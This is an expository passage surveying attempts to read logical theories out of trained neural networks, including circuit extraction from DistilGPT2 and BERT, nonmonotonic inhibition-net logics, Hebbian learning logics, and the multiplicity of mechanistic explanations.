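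A literal translation into logic is possible but unhelpful. Li and colleagues convert versions of the networks that multiply 8-bit numbers, so a finite table can list every possible product. For BERT, they wrote an exact multiplier with 240 AND terms, used it for every multiplication in the attention layers, and got the same answer as before on every validation and test tweet. But such formulas describe arithmetic, so a reader would learn nothing about tweets from them. They therefore looked for a much smaller circuit that keeps only the distinctions the task needs.

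### Three obstacles

Attention is one obstacle. When a network multiplies an activation by a fixed weight, a table can list the result for every activation, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. Cox, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *LEAF* when they built transformers for reprogrammable chips. They put the multiplications by constants into tables and left the rest as arithmetic.

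A circuit fitted to one block may work well alone but less well in a stack, where it receives slightly wrong inputs from the circuits below, and these may be unlike any it was fitted to.

The third obstacle is that the networks make mistakes. BERT misclassifies 17% of its training tweets. A small circuit can make only a few distinctions, and copying those mistakes would use up some of them.

### From activations to short codes

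In the circuit, each token (a word or piece of a word) has one of a limited number of states at every level between blocks, where the network would have a vector. It also has a lexical code that depends only on the token itself. For each attention head, the circuit turns states and lexical codes into short query and key codes. If both codes had four bits, for example, a table could list a whole-number score for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. This small truth table replaces the product of two activations, and standard methods can find its shortest formula.

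Each block works as follows:

1. Look up the score of every pair of tokens, including an adjustment for position.
2. For each token and each head, select the tokens whose scores are within a small margin of the highest. A token is either selected or not, so there are no fractional shares of attention.
3. Count the selected tokens that have a particular state or code. This gives predicates like "head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b".
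4. Apply if-then rules to these predicates and the token's current state to find its next state.

After the last block, each predicate that is true of one designated token adds or subtracts a whole number of votes for each emotion. The circuit outputs the emotion with the most votes.

These predicates can naturally be read as formulas of modal logic. If the tokens are worlds and each head's selections are a reachability relation, "head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b" is the graded formula ◇≥2 b. Each head has its own operator. The same rules apply to short and long tweets.

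The rules in step 4 come from data because a complete table would be far too wide. Suppose a token moves to some state when A and B are both true, but not when both are false or only B is true. If A is never true without B in the training tweets, the shortest rule that fits is "if A". This rule is correct for every observed case, but its prediction for A without B comes from a preference for short rules, not from the network.

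### Replacing the network from the output down

Li and colleagues begin with the last block. They choose the states needed to tell the emotions apart, fit a circuit for that block and freeze it. They then retrain the blocks below to work with the frozen circuit, convert the next block down, and continue until no original block is left. They merge any two states that have almost the same effect on the circuit above.

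They fit every part only on training tweets that the network classifies correctly, which leaves 3,032 of 3,257 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT.

Their Proposition 3.2 bounds the circuit's error rate by the sum of the failure rates of its blocks and its final vote. A block fails on a tweet if, given its target input state, its output differs from the target state in something the next block reads. If DistilGPT2's six blocks and its vote each failed on 3% of tweets, the circuit would be wrong on at most 21%.

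The proof starts with a tweet where nothing fails. The first block passes the right states to the second, so the second also receives its target input, and so on up to the answer. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one failure, and the share of tweets with at least one failure is at most the sum of the shares for each separate failure.

The proof of this result works for any choice of states, although Li and colleagues credit the result to defining them from the top down. The top-down definition does make individual failures rarer, since a block can ignore any distinction that the next block doesn't use. The proposition bounds the rate of wrong labels, not the rate of disagreement with the original network, because its target states come from a partly converted and retrained network. Even a circuit with no failures could therefore work quite differently from the original.

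### How well the circuits work

Li and colleagues compared each circuit with a bag-of-words model fitted on the same tweets. This model gives every word piece a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights. The circuit figures below are averages over three conversions.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | – |
| Its circuit | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Its circuit, with selection by rule | 57.4% | 59.7% |
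| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| BERT | 77.8% | – |
| Its circuit | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Its circuit, with selection by rule | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The main circuits beat the bag of words, but for DistilGPT2 the margin is only 2.5 points of accuracy. They also rely on comparing numerical scores in step 2. In the "selection by rule" versions, each head has a learned rule that uses the tokens' codes and positions to decide which to select, so everything before the final vote is a rule. These versions are the closest to a purely logical theory, but they predict the networks' answers less accurately than the bag of words does.

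A person can trace a single decision, but a whole circuit is too large for anyone to read. The main circuit for DistilGPT2 contains 240,439 literals (predicates or negated predicates), and its final vote uses 2,475 predicates.

### Tracing "So exhausted I could cry"

One test tweet consists of the words "So exhausted I could cry" and a loudly crying face. DistilGPT2's circuit correctly classifies it as sadness, 1,909 votes ahead of joy. Of the 73 predicates that are true, these three count the most:

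| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state a | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state a | +82 | −58 |

The token in state a is the last part of the emoji. A rule in the block below put it there because all of the following were true:

| Condition | In this tweet |
|---|---|
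| Heads 8 and 11 each select a token in state c | Both select "cry" |
| Head 10 selects a token in state d | It selects the emoji itself |
| Some head selects a token with code x | Heads 3 and 10 select "exhausted" |
| Head 4 selects no token in state e | There is none among its selections |

State c also covers "miss", "dep" (as in "depression") and "xiety" (as in "anxiety"), while "feel" and "miss" share code x with "exhausted". The rule therefore means something like "this token appears alongside words of distress". A bag-of-words model can't express this, because it gives the emoji the same weight in every tweet.

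The explanation is far from complete. The three predicates account for 471 votes, about a quarter of the lead. To find out why "cry" is in state c, we would have to follow more rules through the four blocks below. Li and colleagues also don't describe what state e stands for, so we know only that its absence matters.

### Does the circuit describe the network or replace it?

The circuits could be useful as faster replacements for the networks. Li and colleagues estimate that a suitable chip could run the DistilGPT2 circuit in one or two microseconds per tweet, compared with about 900 microseconds for the network on a fast graphics card. However, the circuit's rules may not explain DistilGPT2 itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation drawn from a replacement model explains the replacement, and applies to the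 original only if the replacement is faithful to it.

The retraining is a strong reason for doubt. Li and colleagues convert the last block in its original form, but every other block has already adapted to the circuits above it by the time they convert it. In one run for each network, accuracy rose slightly above the original's after they had replaced one to three blocks, to between 75.2% and 75.7% for DistilGPT2. Agreement with the original had meanwhile fallen to between 82% and 91%, so the process was producing a good classifier that was becoming less like the original network.

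The finished circuits disagree with their networks on about three tweets in ten, and the BERT circuit agrees with BERT on 71%. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports how often pairs of BERT models agree when they are fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. The two models agreed on more than 90% of examples on most tasks, and on 74% on a small task called RTE. The tasks are different, and agreement is easier on RTE because it has only two possible answers, but a second BERT might well predict the first one's answers better than the circuit does.

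Fitting only on correctly classified tweets doesn't seem to be the cause. When Li and colleagues fitted circuits to the networks' answers on all training tweets, agreement fell slightly, from 69.2% to 67.9% for DistilGPT2 and from 70.5% to 70.1% for BERT. These figures come from single runs, and the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Still, the circuits predict the networks' mistakes poorly. DistilGPT2 is wrong on 25.3% of test tweets, and the published averages imply that its circuit gives the same wrong answer on between an eighth and just over half of those.

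However, on 2,000 tweets from unrelated tasks, the circuits agreed with DistilGPT2 on 62.1% and with BERT on 59.1%, while the bags of words agreed on only 42.8% and 46.3%. The circuits have evidently captured something about how the networks treat text that word weights miss. Their agreement was still lower than on the emotion tweets. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in transformers trained on brackets and code, where simplified versions matched the originals less well on new kinds of data.

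All of these figures measure the models' answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) sets two stricter tests: whether both models respond to the same parts of the input, and whether they share internal mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment that comes closer to testing mechanisms. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a replacement model suggested that Claude first identified Texas. When they swapped the "Texas" feature for a "California" one, Claude itself answered "Sacramento". An equivalent test here would be to change the state of "cry" in the circuit, make the corresponding change in DistilGPT2, and compare the effects, but after so much retraining it's unclear what the corresponding change would be.

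Avoiding retraining would not guarantee the same mechanism either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a sparse replacement for a layer that computes absolute values. When one data point appeared often enough in the training data, the replacement developed a special unit for it, which the original layer lacked. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, describes replacements that match the behaviour of a multi-step computation but compute it as a sum of single steps.

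### Rules for features of an unchanged network

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for GPT-2 small without replacing any part of it. Their propositions are features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on each attention head's output and used an existing one with 24,576 features for the inputs.

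For each output feature, they looked for pairs of input features that switch it on. As in the translation into RASP, multiplying out the head's matrices gives a score for each combination. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k, and the value score measures how much k then raises or lowers the output feature. There were about 600 million possible pairs, so they kept the 100 features with the highest value scores, found the 100 best partners for each, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs.

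This produces three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** require one feature now and another earlier. One output feature is active at "then" if "If" came before it. In the temporal logic for transformers, this is then ∧ ◇If.
- **Absence rules** describe what suppresses a feature. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also occurs. The word attracts attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing itself.
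- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each head and found that around 100 skip-gram rules, joined by "or", describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less well. Potential absence rules were common, occurring in over a quarter of features in the first layer according to the paper's abstract, over a third according to its introduction, and a majority of features with skip-gram rules according to its results section.

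Because GPT-2 was unchanged, they could test the absence rules on the network itself. They took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a word expected to suppress it. On average, activation fell further with each copy, so a plain "not" in a rule only approximates the word's effect.

The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly lenient. The rules had to predict only whether a feature was on or off, and the test used the texts that activated the feature most and random texts that did not activate it at all. Random texts seldom contain "If" followed by "then", so a rule that fires too often could still score well, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge.

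The rules also cover only small parts of the model. The input features correspond to particular tokens in the first layer, but in later layers they need descriptions of their own. The feedforward layers have no rules, and Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the rules for separate heads into an account of how GPT-2 predicts the next word.

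## Formulas about whole activation states instead of single neurons

The rules for GPT-2 refer to features that autoencoders found, because the model's individual neurons seldom match single concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if the concepts share neurons, which interpretability researchers call superposition. For example, four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six concepts with two neurons each, and each neuron helps represent three of them. Real networks usually represent concepts as directions in activation space rather than as sets of neurons.

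When a network represents concepts in superposition, we can't assign each neuron its own proposition. If a neuron takes part in representing "cat", "violin" and "rain", we can't tell from its activity alone which of the three is present. Early systems for encoding logic programs in networks, such as KBANN and CILP, relied on assigning one proposition to each neuron, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe. Their designers could reserve a neuron for each proposition, but ordinary training doesn't require this separation.

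### Patterns that stand for propositions

In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) let a proposition stand for a pattern that sets a minimum activation for each neuron in the network. A state represents the proposition if every neuron reaches its minimum. If neurons can only be on or off, the pattern is a set of neurons that must be on. The pattern for "A and B" is the union of the patterns for A and B, so a more specific statement has a larger pattern.

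To find out what follows from A, we hold A's neurons on and let activity spread until nothing changes. B follows if the final state contains B's pattern. In a feedforward network, this is an ordinary forward pass, except that A's pattern may include hidden neurons.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb built a family of logics on this idea. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (2003), he writes A ⇒ B for "if A, then typically B". The formula is true of a network if the final state that A leads to contains B's pattern.

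### Why another premise can remove a conclusion

Suppose a network has four on-off neurons, which for now stand for "bird", "flies", "wings" and "penguin". The "bird" neuron excites the "flies" and "wings" neurons, each with weight 1. The "penguin" neuron excites the "bird" neuron with weight 1 and inhibits the "flies" neuron with weight −1. A neuron switches on if its total input is at least 1.

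| Neurons we hold on | Final state |
|---|---|
| bird | bird, flies, wings |
| penguin | penguin, bird, wings |
| bird and penguin | bird, penguin, wings |

So bird ⇒ flies is true, but (bird ∧ penguin) ⇒ flies is false. The extra premise adds an input of −1 to the neuron for flying, which cancels the input from the bird neuron. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. In classical logic, by contrast, whatever follows from A also follows from A ∧ B.

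In Leitgeb's version of the example, the patterns overlap. "Bird" is {1}, "flies" is {1, 2}, "wings" is {1, 3} and "penguin" is {1, 4}. Neuron 4 has no meaning by itself. Neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. If we hold {1} on, the final state is {1, 2, 3}, which contains the pattern for flying. If we hold {1, 4} on, the final state is {1, 3, 4}, which doesn't. The network needs no connection to make penguins count as birds, because the penguin pattern contains the bird pattern.

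The pattern for "not A" consists of the neurons outside A's pattern, so "does not fly" is {3, 4}. The state {1, 3, 4} contains this pattern, which makes penguin ⇒ ¬flies true. But if we keep the neurons for a flying penguin, {1, 2, 4}, switched on, all four neurons end up on, which Leitgeb interprets as a contradiction. Leitgeb acknowledges that the treatment of "not" and "or" is less well motivated than that of "and".

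Sets of neurons also handle superposition badly. Suppose "cat" is the set of neurons {1, 2}, "car" is {2, 3} and "violin" is {1, 3}. A state that represents both a cat and a car has neurons 1, 2 and 3 on, so it also contains the pattern for a violin. The formula (cat ∧ car) ⇒ violin is therefore true whatever the connections are. Leitgeb's definition lets concepts share neurons, but it can't exclude a concept from a state when the other concepts in that state together include all of its neurons.

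### Which rules the conditionals obey

Even nonmonotonic reasoning usually follows some rules. One is Cautious Monotony: if A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A ∧ B) ⇒ C. For instance, if birds typically fly and typically have wings, then birds that fly typically have wings. A related rule, Cut, lets us drop a premise that already follows from the others.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network that breaks these rules. Neurons 1 and 4 excite each other, 1 excites 2, 4 excites 3, and 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. If we hold neuron 1 on, its signal reaches 2 before the signal through 4 reaches 3, so 2 keeps 3 off. If we start from neuron 4 instead, 3 turns on first and keeps 2 off. Neurons 1 and 4 therefore activate each other but have different consequences, which Cut and Cautious Monotony together forbid. In their simulations, the problem disappeared when inhibition reduced a neuron's activity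 in proportion to its current level instead of adding to a weighted sum.

Leitgeb avoids the problem by requiring that a pattern lead to the same final state from every starting state. The result is an exact match between five logics and five classes of network:

| Logic | Main rules | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cut and Cautious Monotony | Finite nets, with or without cycles, in which every formula's pattern leads to a single final state |
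| CL | C plus Loop: if A₀ ⇒ A₁, A₁ ⇒ A₂ and so on back to A₀, each implies all the others | Nets without cycles |
| P | CL plus Or: if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A ∨ B) ⇒ C | Nets without cycles in which activating more of the meaningful neurons never switches on another |
| CM | C plus Monotonicity: new premises never remove a conclusion | Nets without inhibition |
| M | C plus Contraposition: if A ⇒ B, then ¬B ⇒ ¬A | Nets that meet the conditions for P and have no inhibition |

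Soundness means that the conditionals true of any such network obey the corresponding rules. Completeness means that for every consistent theory that obeys the rules, there is a network that makes exactly the theory's conditionals true. The result for CL comes from Leitgeb's earlier paper *Nonmonotonic reasoning by inhibition nets* (2001), which also shows that nets without cycles correspond to layered neural networks with on-off neurons. *Nonmonotonic logic and neural networks* gives a related correspondence for Hopfield networks, using weighted default assumptions.

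The condition for P is very restrictive. The bird network doesn't meet the condition, because activating neuron 1 switches on neuron 2, although Leitgeb mentions in passing that the network meets it. Without the condition, reasoning by cases can fail. In an example from Balkenius and Gärdenfors, A is {1, 2} and B is {2, 3}. Neurons 1 and 3 each excite neuron 4 more strongly than neuron 2 inhibits it, so A and B each activate neuron 4. The pattern for "A or B" is their overlap, {2}, which only inhibits neuron 4.

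The completeness proofs build a network from a theory, which doesn't help us read a trained network. For logic C, the constructed network has one neuron for each state in a logical model of the theory, plus a neuron that is always on. Soundness does apply to trained networks of the right kind, but it only establishes which rules their conditionals obey. To find out which conditionals are true, we still have to know what the patterns mean and run the network.

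### A trained network as a list of weighted defaults

Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, handle activations between 0 and 1 by treating each neuron as a concept and its activation on an input as the degree to which the input belongs to that concept. The typical members of a concept are the inputs that activate its neuron most. A program can then check a statement such as "typical Cs are Ds" by running the network on a set of inputs. *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* (2021) applies the same approach to networks that group similar inputs without labels.

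This reintroduces the dictionary with one concept per neuron, and with it the problem of superposition. A query can combine neurons with "and", "or" and "not", but someone has to know which combination represents the concept of interest.

The weights themselves can also become formulas. As *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020) explains, a connection from neuron D to neuron C with weight w becomes the default "typical Cs are Ds", with weight w. A neuron for "penguin" might have these three:

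- Typical penguins are birds: +100.
- Typical penguins fly: −70.
- Typical penguins are black: +50.

Suppose Reddy is certainly a bird, flies and is red, so its total is 100 − 70 = 30. Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, black to degree 0.8 and doesn't fly, so its total is 80 + 40 = 120. Opus is the more typical penguin. These totals are the weighted sums that the neuron computes.

If the activation function always rises with its input, ranking inputs by these totals or by activation gives the same order. A function with flat parts, such as the truncated ReLU, can give the same activation to two inputs with different totals. For these functions, *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) requires only that a higher activation come with a higher total. It also shows that most of the standard rules for nonmonotonic reasoning still hold when truth comes in degrees, depending on how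 one formulates the rules.

The list of defaults only restates the network's weights. It becomes useful when a program derives statements that involve many neurons at once. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, tried this on two small trained networks that classify imaginary robots by features such as head shape and jacket colour. Each network has 17 binary inputs encoding six features, and one has three hidden neurons while the other has two. To keep the problem decidable, the method rounds every activation to one of n + 1 equally spaced values. With n = 5, the values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

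The first network had learned, with 100% accuracy, to accept a robot if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The program verified that typical accepted robots satisfy this rule for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9, and each check took less than ten seconds. It correctly rejected two stricter rules, one that left out the red jacket and another that left out one of the three matching shapes. It also verified descriptions of the hidden neurons. For instance, the robots that most strongly activate the first hidden neuron have a red jacket, or have neither a round head nor a round body.

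The second network wrongly rejects some robots that satisfy its target rule. The program found the statement "typical rejected robots violate the rule" to be false with n = 1 but true with n = 5. With more values, "typical" covers only the robots with the lowest output level, and the wrongly rejected robots aren't among them. A statement about typical cases can therefore be true even when the network makes mistakes on other cases.

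The experiment is also too small to show that reasoning from the defaults has an advantage over running the network. The six features allow only 432 robots, and the program considers each combination of inputs separately. Rounding the hidden neurons also means the program checks an approximation of the network, which might behave differently from the original.

### Formulas for what a network learns

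All these logics describe a network with fixed weights. *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) adds an operator for changing the weights. The formula [φ+]ψ means that ψ is true after the network learns from the pattern for φ. The network learns by Hebb's rule, which raises the weight between two connected neurons by a fixed amount whenever both are on.

In their example, input a is on for birds and input b for black-and-white animals. Orcas, zebras and pandas each activate b and an input of their own. Hidden neuron f excites the output "flies" with weight 2, and hidden neuron g inhibits it with weight −2. Input a activates f. The connection from b to g starts at −2, and the connections from the three other inputs to g have weight 3. A neuron switches on when its total weighted input reaches 1.

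The network starts with the wrong answer for penguins. A penguin activates a and b, and only f switches on, so the output is "flies". Each of the three other animals switches on b and g together, so each raises the weight between them by 1:

| Animals learned so far | Weight from b to g | Does a penguin activate "flies"? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | yes |
| orca | −1 | yes |
| orca, zebra | 0 | yes |
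| orca, zebra, panda | 1 | no |

After the orca, zebra and panda updates, a penguin also switches on g, which cancels the signal from f. Input a alone still leads to "flies". In the logic, [orca+][zebra+][panda+](bird ⇒ flies) is true, but the same formula with "penguin" instead of "bird" is false. However, the correction comes only from a shared colour. A magpie would also activate a and b, so the network would now fail to conclude that magpies fly.

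Kisby and colleagues proved that their axioms are sound but left completeness open. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, made progress by considering what happens when the network learns the same pattern over and over, until further repetition no longer affects how activity spreads. By then, the strengthened connections outweigh any inhibition. They proved that we can predict the result from the original network. If Prop(S) is the final state that S leads to, and Reach(S) is everything that connections lead to from S, then after learning A, input B leads to:

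Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

We can apply this to the animal network, after adding connections of weight 0 from the inputs to the output, which the theorem requires:

1. An orca leads to b, g and its own input c. A penguin leads to a, b, f and "flies". The two states share only b.
2. Within the orca's final state, connections lead from b to g.
3. We add g to the penguin's pattern and run the original network on a, b and g. The signals from f and g cancel, so "flies" stays off.

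Repeated learning from orcas alone would therefore correct the answer for penguins. A bird that isn't black and white shares no active neurons with an orca, so learning from orcas can't change the answer for that bird.

The logic contains a modal operator T for typicality and another, K, for reachability. The equation should allow us to replace every formula about learning with a formula about the original network. However, the main axiom for doing this contains a mistake:

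[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ)))

Suppose a network has two neurons, with a connection of weight 0 from the first to the second. If φ denotes both neurons and ψ denotes the second, then under the paper's definitions the left side denotes no neurons, while the right side denotes the second neuron. Replacing Tφ with T¬φ in both places makes the axiom agree with the equation. The equation is unaffected, and the team checked the proof of their main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

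Even with the correction, completeness is conditional. Adding the axioms for learning to a complete set of axioms for T and K together gives a complete logic of repeated Hebbian learning, but Schultz Kisby and colleagues don't know whether their axioms for T and K are complete. The result also requires networks with on-off neurons, no cycles, and connections from every layer to all later layers.

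With completeness, one could build a network that satisfies a formula such as "ψ leads to ρ now, and will still do so after the network learns φ". Schultz Kisby and colleagues see a use for such guarantees in AI alignment, but say the idea is at an early stage.

### How far this is from gradient descent

Today's networks learn by gradient descent. Hebb's rule changes a weight based only on whether two neurons are on together, not on errors in the output. The proof of the equation depends on Hebb's rule never lowering a weight. Gradient descent lowers some weights, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Schultz Kisby and colleagues call a logic of backpropagation an open question that will need new ideas.

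*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (Leuştean and Macovei, 2025) comes closer to ordinary training in one respect, because it uses neurons with graded activations. It expresses the network as a formula of Łukasiewicz logic with fractional coefficients, and the actions of the training process as modal operators. A training run then becomes a sequence of deductions, and the implementation is certified in Lean. But the formulas contain constants for particular weights and inputs, so such a deduction follows only one run. Proving that a program carried out its training steps correctly doesn't show what the network learned from them.

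The conditionals don't depend on how a network was trained, so we could evaluate them in a modern network with suitable thresholds for "on". If A's pattern lies in a hidden layer, evaluating a conditional means forcing those neurons on, which tests their causal effect. But Leitgeb's definition starts with only A's pattern active. A language model processing real text probably never has a few neurons on and all the others off, so the result might not apply to its normal behaviour.

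The formulas about learning also assume that each basic pattern keeps its meaning while the weights change. Kisby and colleagues take the patterns as given and call the choice of neurons for each feature "a major unresolved empirical issue". In a network that learns its own features, training can change which pattern represents "penguin". A formula that compares the network before and after training would then need a new assignment of patterns to concepts for the part about the trained network.

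## Whether a trained network holds a single consistent theory

If a trained network takes a fixed number of bits, the full list of its answers is trivially a theory. The list is consistent because each input gets only one answer, but nobody would learn much from it. Researchers hope to read off a far shorter theory that still holds on inputs they haven't tried.

A trained network may hold no consistent theory. Possible examples are the R-GCNs with no sound Datalog rules and the transformers that Huang and colleagues failed to decompile. Or several theories may fit a network equally well, in which case successfully extracting one doesn't show which the network uses.

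### Five laws of gravity from one network

Planetary motion makes a good test because physicists already know the short theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions of a sun and up to ten planets. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

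To find out which law of gravity it had learned, they did the following:

1. They trained the transformer further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. The training data included two observations from each system used in the test.
2. They collected its predictions at 1,000 random points from the test systems.
3. They ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas could contain the two masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r, and a few operations such as multiplication, sine and reciprocal.
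4. They repeated the search on four more samples of 1,000 points.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't include distance. They keep the force within a factor of two, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 is between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from the smallest simulated orbit to the largest weakens the force by a factor of about 19,600.

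The search can find the right law. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's formula from its predictions on all five samples. In an easier case, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, the search gave m₁/eʳ for the transformer's predictions rather than Newton's formula.

All five formulas describe the same network, which gives one force for each point on each orbit, so we should not conclude that the transformer holds five theories. Each formula is the best fit that the search found for one sample, and their disagreement suggests that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes the predictions in general. The formulas contradict one another because they assign different forces to the same planet. We could remove the contradiction by restricting each formula to its own sample, but then none would apply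 to a planet outside the samples.

The experiment also leaves open what the transformer had learned before the extra training. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so each planet stayed on a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's laws are enough to predict where it goes next. Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's quantities rather than Kepler's, so the transformer might still have had a coherent theory of ellipses that doesn't involve forces.

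Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello seem to group boards by which moves are legal. This is a candidate for an alternative theory, coherent but coarser than one that tracks the exact board. When these networks were trained further to output the board, they often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true board.

Their general measure of whether a network has learned the board is less convincing. For one part of it, they train the network on small sets of randomly labelled boards, then check whether it gives different answers for different boards. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for an untrained one. Yet the pretrained transformer was much better at learning to tell which player had more pieces (95.6% accuracy against 75.4%), so it must have learned something useful about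 the board that this score doesn't capture.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic also has a short theory, the column method taught in schools. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for it in four language models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were problems like "226 − 68 =", with operands and answers small enough to be single tokens.

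To find the parts that matter, they replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the answer changed. The circuit formed by these parts accounted for 96% of the performance of Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation.

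Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns in the operands, such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that matched neurons to a list of such patterns, and it labelled 91% of the important neurons.

They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The effect was stronger when they chose a single problem and switched off neurons belonging to several of its patterns. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics"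 rather than the column method or a memorised table of answers.

A bag of heuristics is still a set of formulas. We can write the subtraction neuron as "if the result is between 150 and 180, add a little to the score of each number from 150 to 180". Rules like this don't contradict one another when they favour different numbers, because the model adds up the scores and outputs the number with the highest total. The votes in the circuits for classifying tweets are added up in the same way. So the finding is evidence that these models' theory of arithmetic is long, not that they lack one. Llama 3 8B has 3,200 important neurons for each operation.

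The length makes the model's mistakes hard to predict. If a model used the column method but handled carries badly, we could predict which problems it would get wrong. The problems that Llama got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected failures on problems with too few applicable rules. Llama failed on these problems because the total support for the correct answer was too small. To predict a mistake, then, we have to add up thousands of small contributions, which is not much easier than running the model.

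There are reasons to be cautious about the word "heuristics". Researchers chose the patterns and counted a neuron as a match if its strongest activations overlapped enough with one of them. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. Simple rules can also combine into a systematic procedure that could reasonably be called an algorithm. For example, if one group of neurons indicates that the result is in the 150s and another that it ends in 8, together they determine that it is 158.

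### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even for a tiny network, several descriptions can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exactly one of p and q is true", which logicians call XOR. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including these two:

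- (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)
- (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q)

In one of two searches for explanations, they tried every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each part with logical operations that fitted their activations. Each part had about 536 valid labellings on average, making 45,543 in total.

In the other, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate placement by intervening on its neurons. They found 159 placements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

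The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a valid part with an extra connection that makes no difference counts as another valid part, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But the two different algorithms can't both be the only way the network computes XOR, and the tests didn't rule out either.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the search that starts with parts of the network found a median of 910,000 explanations, up from 38, and the search that starts with algorithms found 3,700, up from 8. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid parts.

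The differences between these explanations don't matter if we only want to know the network's outputs. All formulas for XOR are logically equivalent, and the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can likewise turn the formulas of two equivalent ReLU networks into each other, so we can check outputs with whichever formula is shortest. But the differences matter to an engineer who wants to change one step of the computation, because the explanations differ on what the steps are and where they happen.

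Méloux and colleagues consider whether to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that allows prediction and control. They point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results.

### How a map can make any algorithm fit

Suppose researchers claim that a network follows an algorithm that computes an intermediate variable v. A common test comes from a framework called causal abstraction. We run the algorithm on a base input, but give v the value it has on a source input. We then make the same substitution inside the network and check whether the two answers agree.

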